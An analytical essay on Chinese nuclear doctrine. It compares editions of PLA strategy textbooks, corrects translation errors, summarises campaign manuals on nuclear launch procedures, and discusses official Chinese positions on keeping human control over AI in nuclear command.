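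Clay and Lee present their work as a study note and leave open why NDU made the nuclear changes. The total of 1,200 edits can also mislead, because a corrected title counts as much as a deleted principle. Much of the revision must have been routine updating. The PLA set up its Joint Logistic Support Force in September 2016, too late for the 2017 edition, and the coast guard joined the People's Armed Police in 2018, so the editors had to update every passage on either one. Anyone who searches that many edits for a pattern will probably find one. The handful of nuclear edits deserves attention only because most of them point in the same direction.

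### Fewer limits on the nuclear force

| Subject | 2017 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the nuclear force | Three statements set limits | NDU removed all three |
| Having "a bit fewer" weapons | The phrase recurs | NDU dropped most of the references |
| The air force | No stated role in nuclear deterrence | NDU added one |
| Strategic strikes | Passages include the word "nuclear" | NDU cut the word |
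| The navy | Passages include the word "nuclear" | NDU cut the word |

The first three edits all make the text less restrictive. The 2020 edition discusses keeping the nuclear force small less than the 2017 edition did, and adds that another service has a part in nuclear deterrence.

Chapter 8 of the 2020 edition still quotes the phrase "a bit fewer" (少一点, *shao yidian*) from Mao's advice on nuclear weapons. But the passage puts more weight on effectiveness, so students in 2020 saw the old limit on numbers mainly where NDU qualified it.

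The Rocket Force's official motto had moved in the same direction. Before the military reforms of 2015, the missile force was required to be "lean and effective, with both nuclear and conventional weapons" (精干有效、核常兼备). Afterwards the requirement became "both nuclear and conventional, deterring and fighting across all domains" (核常兼备、全域慑战). The comparison comes from *2015年中共軍事改革後火箭軍發展之研析* (謝, 2021), a study by a retired colonel in Taiwan. "Lean" dropped out of the motto, although NDU kept it in chapter 20 to describe the nuclear force. The omission proves little by itself, because an eight-character motto can't include everything, but it suggests that the textbook's wording followed a wider change in language.

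### Secrecy or a blurred threshold

Clay and Lee suggest two explanations for the nuclear edits. NDU may have become more secretive about nuclear matters in a book that foreigners can buy, or the edits may reflect a blurring of the threshold between conventional and nuclear use. If "nuclear strategic strikes" becomes "strategic strikes", the reader can no longer tell which kind of warhead the officers mean, and the officers themselves may no longer distinguish the two as sharply.

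Secrecy is a good explanation for the cuts in the navy passages. NDU reveals less to foreign planners by printing less about which forces have nuclear tasks, and AMS's strategists had recommended some ambiguity in 2013. But editors who wanted to hide nuclear tasks would be unlikely to add a new one for the air force, so secrecy is a poor explanation for that change. The air force role may no longer have been much of a secret, however. In October 2019 the PLA had flown a new bomber, the H-6N, over Beijing, and foreign analysts believed it was meant to carry nuclear missiles.

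Chapter 8 is evidence against the idea of a blurred threshold, because the editors kept the division of labor between nuclear forces, which retaliate, and conventional forces, which protect China's wider interests. If they had wanted to teach officers to treat the two kinds of weapon as interchangeable, they should have changed that division first.

The missing word may have a more mundane explanation. Conventional missiles have become precise enough to do things that once required a nuclear warhead, and chapter 8 describes the gap in combat effect between the two as narrowing. "Strategic strike" may therefore have become the more accurate term. That would widen the category without changing who can order a nuclear launch, or when.

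Comparing the sentences around each cut would help separate these explanations, and anyone with both Chinese editions can already do it. If NDU removed "nuclear" but left behind details that make sense only for nuclear weapons, such as protection from fallout, the editors were probably concealing the subject. If they rewrote the passage to include conventional missiles, they meant to broaden it.

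An editor worried about secrets should also have trimmed passages on satellites, cyber units and other sensitive subjects. Wuthnow's comparison provides modest evidence against that explanation, because the 2020 edition added a whole section on strategic reconnaissance and early warning, but nuclear weapons may have their own secrecy rules.

Internal documents would be stronger evidence. A restricted manual compiled after 2017 that kept the word "nuclear" in the corresponding passages would support the secrecy explanation. A manual with one procedure for all strategic strikes, in which commanders chose the warhead late, would instead suggest a blurred threshold between conventional and nuclear use. Exercises in which the same units switched from conventional to nuclear missiles without a separate CMC order would also suggest this. No such manual is public.

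Neither explanation accounts well for the three deleted limits. The government publicly promises to keep the force at the minimum that security requires, so a limit on its size is hardly a secret, and such a limit has nothing to do with when a war turns nuclear. The simplest reading is that someone expected the force to grow. Foreign researchers found the first of China's new silo fields in mid-2021, less than a year after NDU published the book, so parts of the PLA were already planning or building the fields during the revision. NDU's editors may not have known about them and might only have heard that the old sentences were out of date.

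### From following to leading

The edits on artificial intelligence are easier to interpret. Where the 2017 edition described war under "informatized" conditions, NDU's editors often wrote "informatized and intelligentized" in 2020. They also changed the PLA's aim in technology from following other countries to leading them, and removed a warning against technology traps set by stronger powers.

Some of the edits in the first group were probably mechanical. The longer formula (信息化智能化条件下) occurs twice in the Chinese text of chapter 8. The first is in the discussion of space, where NDU's strategists write that satellites matter more and more in wars fought under these conditions, which is at least a claim about technology. The other introduces a list of ways to send a message to an opponent: radio, television, the internet and new media. That sentence would mean the same with the old wording,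 because nothing in it depends on artificial intelligence. Such an edit reflects a change in the party's approved description of modern war, and is almost no evidence of what NDU's strategists thought machines would do.

A new formula in a textbook also doesn't mean that the CMC had changed the kind of war it was preparing for. More than four years after the revision, Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, wrote only that the PLA might replace "winning informatized wars" with "winning intelligentized wars" in its strategic guidelines. Both work at a research institute of Taiwan's defense establishment and would have had good reason to report the change if they had seen it.

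The other two edits are related. A technology trap is a program that a rich country promotes partly so that poorer rivals will ruin themselves trying to match it. A country that follows others is especially exposed because it bases its own programs on what the leader appears to be building. A country that intends to lead needs the warning less because, at least in theory, it chooses its own direction. NDU's editors may also have decided that hesitation was now the bigger danger. If officers believe that artificial intelligence will decide the next war, the skeptics among them could still cite a warning about traps to argue for delay.

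The 2020 edition keeps some caution about spending, and chapter 8 still warns against an arms race. To reconcile that warning with the aim of leading, an officer could be frugal with missiles and ambitious with software, though NDU never says this.

"Leading" described an ambition when NDU printed it. In 2024, Chai and Hsieh expected American restrictions on technology, among other causes, to keep China behind the United States in military artificial intelligence in the short term. They thought the PLA would compensate by concentrating on particular areas of warfare, or by combining existing equipment into new tactics. They write that the PLA would want to lead because intelligentization offers it a "window of opportunity" to close a generational gap in capability, or even to change how wars work, which a follower couldn't do.

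None of the edits on artificial intelligence that Clay and Lee describe concerns nuclear command. The revision made NDU's students more likely to believe the PLA must have intelligent technology, and it removed one reason to doubt this. An officer who later worked on missile warning would bring that belief to the job but would not have learned from the textbook how to apply it.

### Reversals in the English chapter 8

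Clay and Lee had to work from the Chinese because comparing English versions would have shown apparent edits that NDU never made. CSIS's translation of chapter 8 renders a phrase that occurs twice in the Chinese first as "informatization and intelligenzation" and then as "information and intelligence". A search for "intelligentization" in the English chapter returns no results.

The table gives some of the chapter's other errors with a more accurate reading.

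| Chinese | Published English | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| 后发制人 (*houfa zhiren*) | "pre-emptive measures" | Striking after the enemy has struck |
| 有一点、少一点 (*you yidian, shao yidian*) | "a little more, a little less" | Have some, but keep them few |
| "足够、有效"的核打击力量 (*zugou, youxiao*) | an "effective enough" number of nuclear weapons | A "sufficient and effective" nuclear strike force |
| 不怕压 (*bu pa ya*) | "fear of pressure" | Not fearing pressure |
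| 有效的战略威慑 (*youxiao de zhanlüe weishe*) | "Effective warfare" | Effective strategic deterrence |

The first error is the most serious. NDU's strategists accuse the United States of a strategy of 先发制人 (*xianfa zhiren*), gaining control by acting first. China's own principle changes one character, replacing 先 ("first") with 后 ("after"), a contrast any Chinese officer would notice. In English, the American strategy becomes a "pre-emptive strike" and the Chinese principle becomes "pre-emptive measures", so the two countries seem to follow the same principle.

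A careful reader without Chinese could have caught this error, because two paragraphs earlier the same translation correctly renders the same four characters as acting "only after being attacked". When a translated military text contradicts itself on a basic principle, a translation error is at least as likely as a contradiction in the original.

The English translation renders Mao's advice as "a little more, a little less," which makes him sound indifferent to the number of weapons. Clay and Lee recorded the disappearance of this same phrase, but someone who read their study and then checked the English chapter to see what had survived would not recognize it.

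Some errors predate the translation. The Chinese text on CSIS's page was produced from scanned pages by optical character recognition, which introduced errors by substituting characters that look alike. Even the chapter title has 战赂 instead of 战略 (*zhanlüe*, "strategy"), and the second character of 战赂 means "bribe". A Chinese reader can easily correct such errors, but they can mislead a translator. The word for "aim", 目的, often appears as 日的, which begins with the character for "day". That almost certainly explains why the English has China "ensuring that the day of defeat is achieved without war". In the NDU original, deterrence should achieve the aim of subduing the enemy without fighting.

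The scanning software also caused the English translation to lose the threat to disarm an opponent at the maximum level of nuclear deterrence. It put two lines in the wrong order and split the phrase 解除对方的武装 ("disarm the other side"). "Disarm" ended up at the end of the passage, and the leftover word for "arms" became part of "the armed threat of the first large-scale nuclear strike". The English is grammatical, so the reader has no sign that a word is missing.

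The scan doesn't excuse "pre-emptive measures". The four characters are intact there.

### "Military intelligence" and "nuclear and permanent"

The China Aerospace Studies Institute released its machine translation of the whole book in January 2022, the same month as Clay and Lee's study. The translation's most confusing recurring error is rendering 军事智能化 (*junshi zhinenghua*) as "military intelligence", an established English term for spying and reconnaissance. The software dropped the final character, 化, which works like the English ending "-ization".

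The correct reading is "military intelligentization", as in the English title of Chai and Hsieh's article. The difference matters on page 185, where NDU describes the "rapid development of military intelligentization", in Wuthnow's translation. If the term is translated as "military intelligence", the sentence seems to be about the growth of spy agencies, and a reader looking for artificial intelligence would miss one of the book's clearest statements on it.

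Replacing every "military intelligence" with "intelligentization" would correct this mistake in some sentences but introduce errors in others, because the English phrase stands for more than one Chinese term. It can correctly translate 军事情报 (*junshi qingbao*), information about an enemy. In the CSIS version of chapter 8, people's war is a type of deterrence related to "national and military intelligence", but the Chinese is 国情军情 (*guoqing junqing*), the circumstances of the country and its armed forces. NDU's strategists meant that people's war suits a country with a large population and a history like China's.

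"Nuclear and permanent" is a mistranslation of another abbreviation, 核常 (*he chang*), which Chinese military writers use for "nuclear and conventional", taking one character from each word. On its own, 常 can mean "constant" or "regular", so the software translated it as "permanent". The phrase refers to a force with both nuclear and conventional missiles, which is also how 謝 describes the Rocket Force's arsenal.

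The error was still circulating in July 2026, when a podcast of the translated textbook posted *Chapter 20* of Science of Military Strategy 2020. In it, the Rocket Force improves its "nuclear and permanent force system", where "permanent" should be "conventional". The software translated the same abbreviation correctly earlier in the sentence, in "both nuclear and conventional and global deterrence". That phrase is the Rocket Force's motto, and the software probably handled it as a set expression. Even there, the translation omits "fighting" from 慑战 (*she zhan*), which means deterring and fighting.

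The Chinese phrase concerns only which kinds of missile the Rocket Force has, but a listener could take "permanent" to mean that China keeps nuclear missiles on permanent duty. Because Chapter 20 also calls for a constant high state of alert, the mistranslation seems to confirm that the nuclear force is always ready to launch on warning, which is the reading that matters most to foreign planners. Any evidence for launch on warning in that chapter has to come from the passages about alert and early warning.

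## How internal campaign manuals describe ordering and carrying out a nuclear counterattack

The PLA's manuals on campaigns, its term for large operations within a war, covered what a nuclear launch order contains and what a crew does after firing. The AMS and NDU editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* leave out these details. Missile officers trained on *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004), while officers from every service studied *The Science of Campaigns* (2006).

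### How the manuals reached foreign readers

The PLA marked the missile manual "Top Secret", yet by 2012 China specialists around Washington had about eight original copies, and there were more in Taiwan and on the American west coast. Wortzel (2012), in *Nuclear Disinformation, or Reassuring Policy?*, found this suspicious. He had served twice as a U.S. military attaché in China and knew that intelligence officers can work for years to get one such document. Perhaps PLA leaders who refused to discuss nuclear doctrine with the U.S. government wanted to reassure it by other means, or perhaps they wanted it to cut its own forces while China hid a much larger arsenal.

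Wortzel took the second possibility seriously partly because a retired Russian general had credited China with 1,600 to 1,800 warheads. That estimate now looks much too high, since specialists still put the number at about 290 in 2019. The manual's order of events also matches a public official Chinese account quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, in which the missile force goes on alert under a nuclear threat and counterattacks after a nuclear attack.

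A committee of military educators wrote the missile manual under the supervision of the PLA's General Command, according to Kulacki (2014), who translated its most disputed section. The manual drew on more than 30 years of PLA thinking about missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Space Strategy* (2019). Foreign scholars give the editor's name as Yu Jin, Yu Jixun or Yu Xijun.

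NDU faculty wrote *The Science of Campaigns*, and almost all officers in the PLA's senior academies study it, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Science of Campaigns* page. The PLA restricted the 2000 edition to internal readers, but PLA bookstores sold a study guide to it. *China's Nuclear Forces* (Wortzel 2007) relied on that guide, and much of what foreigners know about the steps of a counterattack comes from it. Cunningham and Fravel found the nuclear counterattack campaign in both the 2000 and 2006 editions, though some of the steps may have changed.

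The China Aerospace Studies Institute has published an English translation of the missile manual in its *ITOW* ("In Their Own Words") series. The institute lists the translation next to its first quarterly update for 2026, so it probably appeared early that year. No newer campaign manual for the Rocket Force seems to be public. The PLA does still revise some specialized texts. For example, AMS has published two editions of its textbook on space operations.

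The age of the manuals matters most when interpreting the word "warning". In 2007 Wortzel wrote that China had no real-time global surveillance from space and would have to learn of an impending nuclear attack from human intelligence. An officer who read about warning in 2004 would have thought of a report, perhaps days ahead, that an enemy was preparing to attack, rather than a satellite alert with 25 minutes left.

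The principles have probably changed less than the procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Xi Jinping's Thoughts on China's Nuclear Weapons* reports that nothing in Xi's 2012 speech to the missile force suggests he sees the arsenal's purpose differently from his predecessors.

### Warning and readiness

In normal times, missile units train and maintain their equipment. If the Central Military Commission learns that an enemy may use nuclear weapons, it raises the alert, and units either prepare to move to firing positions or move there at once. Many of these positions are in tunnels. At the highest alert, the warheads, fuel and support crews are with the missiles, and the units wait for a launch order.

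Wortzel found three levels of readiness in the study guide. *Making China's nuclear war plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012), which draws on the guide and several other PLA texts, describes four. Cunningham numbers the levels in the opposite direction, so a missile unit on "third" alert could be doing routine maintenance or be ready to fire, depending on whose numbering is used.

| State of the force | Wortzel | Lewis and Xue | Cunningham |
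|---|---|---|---|
| Routine training and maintenance | Third class | Standing alert | First tier |
| Preparing for a possible launch | Second class | Class 3, then Class 2 | Second tier |
| Ready to fire on order | First class | Class 1 | Third tier |

In Lewis and Xue's account, the CMC orders a Class 3 alert when intelligence shows that an attack is probable. It orders a Class 2 alert when an attack is under way but the leadership has not yet decided how to respond. All missile bases, and the air-defense and ground units that protect them, then go to maximum readiness. A force with its warheads in storage could hardly finish these steps in the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, so the sequence suits a country that expects to absorb the first attack.

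### Surviving underground

The study guide tells the missile force to protect its ability to counterattack, then concentrate its fire. The leadership chooses the war positions in peacetime and spreads them over a wide area. Units prepare for precision weapons, air raids, enemy special forces and surprise attacks, and they plan how to restore their ability to launch quickly. Cunningham adds that the force has reserve and rear command posts, which are empty in peacetime and staffed when the alert level rises.

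Wortzel concluded that enough missiles had to survive for three to five days, after which their crews would come out and retaliate. When the missile force practiced this in 2004, it stopped the exercise on the third day because spoiled food had given the troops vomiting and diarrhea. Its logistics department then changed the rations so that crews could stay sealed in for longer. The force's own newspaper reported this, which is good evidence that the force trained to ride out an attack, because it is unlikely to have invented the food poisoning to mislead American planners.

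### The decision and the order

The missile manual states that officers will strike only once an enemy has attacked China with nuclear weapons (p. 298). They need an order from the "Supreme Command" (*tongshuaibu*). PLA historians also use this term for General Eisenhower's headquarters in the Second World War, but Wortzel reports that American specialists agree it means the CMC when the subject is nuclear missiles.

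The Politburo Standing Committee decides whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons and then hands authority to the CMC, according to Lewis and Xue. The CMC settles the targets and the operational plan with the committee's general approval. The same person normally leads both bodies, as Xi does now.

In 2013, AMS's strategists only hinted that China would aim at cities, but the study guide lists them explicitly. Its list of targets begins with political and economic centers, "especially important urban areas", where an attack would shock the population and break its will to fight. Power stations, oil refineries and other infrastructure come next, followed by transport networks, military bases and deployed forces.

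The guide also lists destroying the enemy's command system as an aim of the counterattack, second only to weakening the enemy's will. This would work against the hope in AMS's 2013 book that a nuclear exchange would end after China's counterattack, because a government that had lost contact with its missile crews might be unable to stop them.

Officers do most of the planning long before a crisis. Lewis and Xue report that the missile force had written several tens of operational plans and hundreds of numbered cards for different kinds of launch. Each card gives the coordinates of the targets, the missiles and warheads to use, the height of the explosions, the launch sequence and the intended effect. The launch order can therefore be short, giving the battalions, the card numbers, a time limit and the crews' escape plan. A short order probably has a better chance of getting through when an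 enemy is jamming communications.

The CMC sends its firing instructions in two parts. A preparatory order tells mobile units when to enter their presurveyed launch sites and tells silo crews to inspect their missiles. They may fire only after receiving a formal order. In an emergency, the CMC can skip the preparatory order when it raises the force to the highest alert, but Lewis and Xue describe no such exception for the launch.

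The order is sent in code, and officers must authenticate it. The missile manual provides for the backups Cunningham describes, in which orders bypass a destroyed base (p. 336) or officers carry them by hand (p. 349).

### Launch and further strikes

Before firing, each unit's commander checks the condition of every missile and warhead and reports it to headquarters. The crew fires within the time limit and then moves to the location given in the order, because a launch gives away its position. Afterwards, the unit receives new intelligence and reconnaissance results.

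These provisions make sense only if some crews may have to fire again. The plans that Lewis and Xue describe extend to full-scale nuclear war. But neither they nor Wortzel mentions any standing permission for a unit to fire a second time, so each new strike would presumably need its own order from the CMC.

### What people do and what machines do

| Step | People | Automated command system |
|---|---|---|
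| Warning | Staff judge whether an attack is likely | Combines intelligence from different sources |
| Readiness | The CMC orders each higher level | Transmits the order |
| Decision | The Politburo Standing Committee and the CMC decide | Manages and displays information |
| Order | Officers authenticate it | Transmits it, bypassing lost headquarters |
| Launch | Crews check the missiles and fire | Lets distant commanders watch |

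A reference work that the missile force published in 2012 divides tasks between people and computers in much the same way. In Cunningham's translation, it describes command systems in terms of "human-machine interaction" and lists managing data, displaying it and monitoring among the computers' tasks, but not choosing whether to retaliate.

PLA writers of the time insisted on human judgment. One specialist in command systems wrote that no computer would ever "substitute for the strength and utility of the human brain". Wortzel inferred from such statements that the PLA would probably also reject automatic locks on its warheads, but officers who insist on human judgment can still accept a device that limits what people can do. Cunningham later judged that China probably has technical locks, so Wortzel's inference was probably wrong.

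The manuals predate both intelligentization and the Chinese government's pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, so what follows about how the PLA will use artificial intelligence is inference.

Strict central command would rule out a program that could launch missiles if China's leaders were dead or out of reach, because it would in effect delegate the decision in advance, to a machine instead of a general. The manuals deal with broken communications through backup command posts and officers traveling by road. These measures keep the launch decision with the leaders alone.

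The missile force already ran computer simulations to refine its targeting, so a better program for writing the target cards would be a small step. A program that recommended a card to the CMC during a war would be a much larger step, but it would not break any rule in the manuals as long as a person sent the order.

Central command may even make such advice more attractive, because every important report goes to a few people at the top and nobody below them may decide in their place. It would also make bad advice more dangerous. If the CMC believed a false warning because of a program's advice, its order would still be valid, and the crews would have no authority to question it.

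Artificial intelligence could also spread to nuclear units from conventional ones. Each missile base commands both nuclear and conventional brigades. Lewis and Xue report that nuclear units strike only after the enemy has struck, whereas conventional units should fire first to seize the initiative. Heginbotham, Chase and colleagues (2017), in *China's Evolving Nuclear Deterrent*, note the lack of firewalls between the two forces. A base that adopted targeting software for its conventional missiles might also come to rely on it for nuclear planning. However, Cunningham found that the two forces' command systems had become more separate over time, which would make this less likely.

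### Does the missile manual lower the nuclear threshold?

The last section of the manual's chapter on deterrence (pp. 294–296) bears the title "Lowering the Nuclear Coercion Threshold (Adjusting Nuclear Policy)". It concerns a war in which a nuclear-armed enemy is bombing China heavily with conventional weapons and the PLA has no good way to resist. In Kulacki's translation, the missile force should then threaten nuclear attack, on the leadership's orders, in four cases:

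- The enemy threatens nuclear power plants, and an attack could release radiation.
- The enemy threatens large hydroelectric plants or similar targets on which many lives depend.
- The enemy threatens serious bombing of Beijing, other cities, or political and economic centers.
- China is losing a conventional war so badly that the survival of the nation is in danger.

The force would first issue warnings through television, the internet and other media, then display its strength, and then hold launch exercises. The strongest threat would be to announce which targets China intended to hit.

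Many American specialists read the section as a change to no first use, or at least an exception to it. Part of the difficulty is the title, where "coercion" is probably Kulacki's translation of *weishe*, which others translate as "deterrence". China would lower the threshold for making a nuclear threat, not the threshold for carrying one out. But one subheading in the translation omits "coercion" and reads only "Lowering the Nuclear Threshold", which a reader who saw it alone would naturally take to mean nuclear use.

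Kulacki thinks the threat is a bluff. The manual repeatedly reminds officers of no first use, including on page 298, two pages after the disputed section ends. China's arsenal was small and off alert, and starting a nuclear war with the United States while losing a conventional one would have been a disaster. The manual also forbids missile units from deciding on these threats themselves. Kulacki takes this as a sign that the leadership wanted to make the threat without being drawn into a nuclear war.

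Kulacki argues that a bluff could work even though it contradicts China's famous promise, because many Americans doubt the promise and a U.S. president could not be sure that China was bluffing. The president would also have to worry that Beijing might lose control of some weapons in the confusion of a crisis.

Some of the wording does not fit this reading. The manual says that if threats fail to stop the enemy, China should be in a favorable position "after switching to nuclear attack". It also says China should show "that we do as we say", so that its next threat will be believable. Kulacki concedes that the passage could mean China would go on to attack, but he thinks it is advice to leave room to back down. Page 298 doesn't settle the matter, because it restates China's policy, while the disputed section is about what happens once the leadership has adjusted that policy.

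Kulacki's interpretation is probably the better one, because the section gives detailed instructions for making threats and none for a first strike. The section shows that the PLA taught missile officers to threaten nuclear use in a conventional war, but not that the leadership would have approved such a threat. Kulacki writes that many Chinese experts believe the leadership never would.

A conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles is not among the four cases, although foreign specialists worry about it most. Lewis and Xue do include it, writing that a non-nuclear attack on missile silos or command posts could bring the force to its highest alert and that possible responses include nuclear retaliation against the attacker's homeland. This seems inconsistent with page 298. Wortzel spoke to a Chinese professor who had urged planners in the PLA and the government to consider a nuclear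 response to such an attack. The planners were unenthusiastic, and senior officers insisted on keeping the pledge.

Wortzel suspected that China might launch a "preemptive nuclear counterattack" if it learned that an enemy was about to strike. He noted that the study guide mentions advance warning and that the PLA accepts sudden first strikes in conventional war. But the guide allows a nuclear counterattack "only after the enemy carries out a nuclear surprise attack". Cunningham, who cites the same guide, writes that a warning would put the missile force on alert so that it could survive. Cunningham's reading is more natural because the guide discusses shelter at length.

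The manual tells the missile force to prepare fully for nuclear retaliation while China is making threats, partly because real preparations make a threat more believable. Even if China were bluffing, American officers watching by satellite would see a force getting ready to fire. Kulacki thinks the writers knew this might provoke the United States into striking first. Most of the Chinese strategists whom Cunningham and Fravel studied were less concerned, and did not expect anyone to mistake China's ambiguity about no first use for preparations to use nuclear weapons first.

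## Government statements and observed forces as checks on the textbooks

In April 2026 China's government briefly described what its nuclear forces do in peacetime, under a nuclear threat and after a nuclear attack. The description is nearly six years newer than SMS 2020 and 22 years newer than the missile force's campaign manual. Foreign governments and researchers have also counted China's silos, missiles and satellites. The official statements help show whether the textbooks match declared policy, and the counts help show whether the PLA has built what the textbooks called for.

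### Nuclear policy from 2019 to 2026

China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* in 2019, thirteen months before NDU published SMS 2020. In the white paper, the government renewed its no-first-use pledge and its promise to keep its nuclear capability at a "minimum level". It said its nuclear weapons were meant to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China, almost exactly the purpose AMS's strategists had given in 2013. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*, the nuclear passages largely repeated those of 2015.

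NDU's SMS 2020 gives the air force a part in nuclear deterrence, which the government's 2019 white paper does not. The white paper lists deterrence and counterattack among the capabilities of the navy and the Rocket Force, but for the air force it lists strategic early warning, air strikes, air and missile defense and several other tasks, not nuclear deterrence. NDU may simply have updated the text to reflect the H-6N bomber, which the PLA had shown in public between the two publications.

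The white paper also helps interpret page 388 of the textbook, where NDU tells the Rocket Force to use intelligent technology for "asymmetric checks". In the white paper, the government wants the same force to improve its "strategic counter-balance capability". The Chinese word for "counter-balance" is *zhiheng*, which the translation engine probably rendered as "checks" in the textbook. This makes it more likely that NDU meant offsetting an opponent's strengths rather than verifying missile warnings.

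In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office wrote that China was improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", along with its ability to survive an attack. AMS's strategists had called for all five improvements on page 148 of SMS 2013. AMS may not have persuaded anyone, since the CMC could have settled on the list before the book appeared, but the page was still a good guide to later policy.

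China's white paper on arms control was the first official statement on nuclear policy since the world learned how fast the arsenal was growing, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. The government explained the growth only in general terms and gave no number of warheads, writing that openness about intentions matters most. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected this to disappoint many readers but thought more detail had never been likely.

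China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the country's nuclear alert levels in April 2026 in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report to the treaty's other members. According to the report, China's nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times. If the country comes under a nuclear threat, the CMC orders a higher alert, both to prepare a counterattack and to deter the enemy. If China is attacked with nuclear weapons, it strikes back. The campaign manuals give the same sequence, so they still seem accurate on this point.

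NDU's SMS 2020 is harder to reconcile with the government's word "moderate", because it calls for the Rocket Force to be on constant high alert, which is plainly a higher level. The text may refer to conventional missiles, or to a goal that the force has not reached. The government also has a reason to choose a mild word for foreign readers. In 2019 it wrote only of an "appropriate level of readiness", which could describe almost any alert level.

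NDU's strategists would move nuclear weapons as a signal when any serious crisis was building, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions only a nuclear threat as a reason to activate nuclear forces. The ministry's position is closer to the limit that AMS's strategists set in 2013.

Like NDU, the official documents call for early warning and rapid response but do not state whether China would launch on warning, before impact. Their phrase "suffers a nuclear attack" suggests that warheads have already exploded, but a single verb in an English translation is weak evidence.

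### Intelligent warfare in official documents

In 2019 the government said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", just before admitting that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed better informatization and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". NDU's strategists agreed about the order of the stages and also kept informatization in the leading position. But they told officers that the PLA should aim to lead in technology, while the government warned of "technology surprise" and a widening gap. The difference probably has more to do with the readers than with the policy, since a government that wants to look unthreatening has good reason to stress how far behind it is, and a university that trains generals has good reason to encourage ambition.

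In the 2025 white paper's section on military AI, the government denies taking part in an AI arms race. The official English says that China "advances its military intelligence", which almost certainly should read "military intelligentization". The government's translators seem to have made the same mistake as the software that translated SMS 2020.

Elsewhere in the paper, the government lists AI, along with space and cyber technology, among the developments that are upsetting the balance between offense and defense and so threatening strategic stability. The government is worried here about what one country could do to another's nuclear forces, which has no direct bearing on whether software should help command China's own.

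Sixteen months after SMS 2020, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's principles for military AI in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ministry wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also asked countries to train operators, hold humans ultimately responsible, and avoid premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences.

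The ministry did not mention nuclear weapons. If the principles apply to them, the requirement that people can suspend a system at any time has to apply before launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The word "relevant" leaves open which systems the ministry meant. More importantly, a program that tells the CMC whether an attack is under way is not a weapon system, so China could build one without breaking the rule as written. The warning about premature use would be a better basis for objecting to such a program.

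### The Lima affirmation of 2024

When Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima on November 16, 2024, both affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

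China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson repeated the point in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) and added, as the Americans had, that both countries should be prudent in developing military AI.

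The sentence rules out letting a machine decide to launch, even if the leadership is dead or the sensors report an attack. China's existing rules already reserved the decision for people, so Beijing gave up little by affirming this. But the affirmation publicly associated Xi with the principle, and it stated the principle in terms of people and machines, which the strategy books had not done.

The affirmation covers only the decision. Before that, someone or something has to detect the incoming missiles, judge whether the track is real, estimate how many Chinese weapons will survive, and prepare the options. Afterwards, the order has to reach the crews. The two presidents did not mention any of these steps or define "control". If Xi approved a program's recommendation within a minute, a human would have made the decision, as the affirmation requires, but the program might have determined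 which option he chose. The affirmation is not a treaty and gives neither country a way to check on the other.

In September 2024, two months before Xi accepted the Lima wording, a summit on military AI in Seoul called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign. "All actions" could include judging a warning and preparing a plan, which the Lima wording does not cover. That narrower scope may be why Xi accepted it, although China may have refused the Seoul text for other reasons.

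SMS 2020 predates both the position paper and Lima, so its omission of human control is not evidence that the PLA disagrees with the principle. A new NDU edition would be a much better test, because if it still didn't discuss the roles of people and machines in nuclear command, it would be leaving out a principle that the chairman of the CMC had endorsed.

### What China has and has not repeated

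China has not regularly repeated the Lima sentence on its own. Five months after the meeting, the government sent the United Nations its views on military AI in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It again asked for human control of "relevant weapon systems" and left out nuclear weapons. The section on military AI in the November 2025 white paper does the same. Both documents were natural places for the sentence, and including it would not have committed China to anything new.

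Days after that white paper, a UN resolution offered an opportunity to go further. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covers AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry the orders. The resolution demands human control and oversight of those systems as a whole and urges nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming this. It passed with 118 votes in favor, nine against and 44 abstentions.

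The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the text. China abstained, for reasons similar to theirs, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research school in Singapore. The three Western powers had complained that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Although an abstention is milder than a no vote, China had already accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and then declined to endorse it for the systems that support that decision.

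In 2026 Chinese diplomats continued to support human control in general terms but avoided new commitments. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that neither country joined a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. In June China's disarmament ambassador called military AI "an irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

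In September, Xi himself urged President Trump at the White House to keep AI "under human control", in the words of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help if a faulty program raised a false alarm, provided that someone answered before the leaders had to decide.

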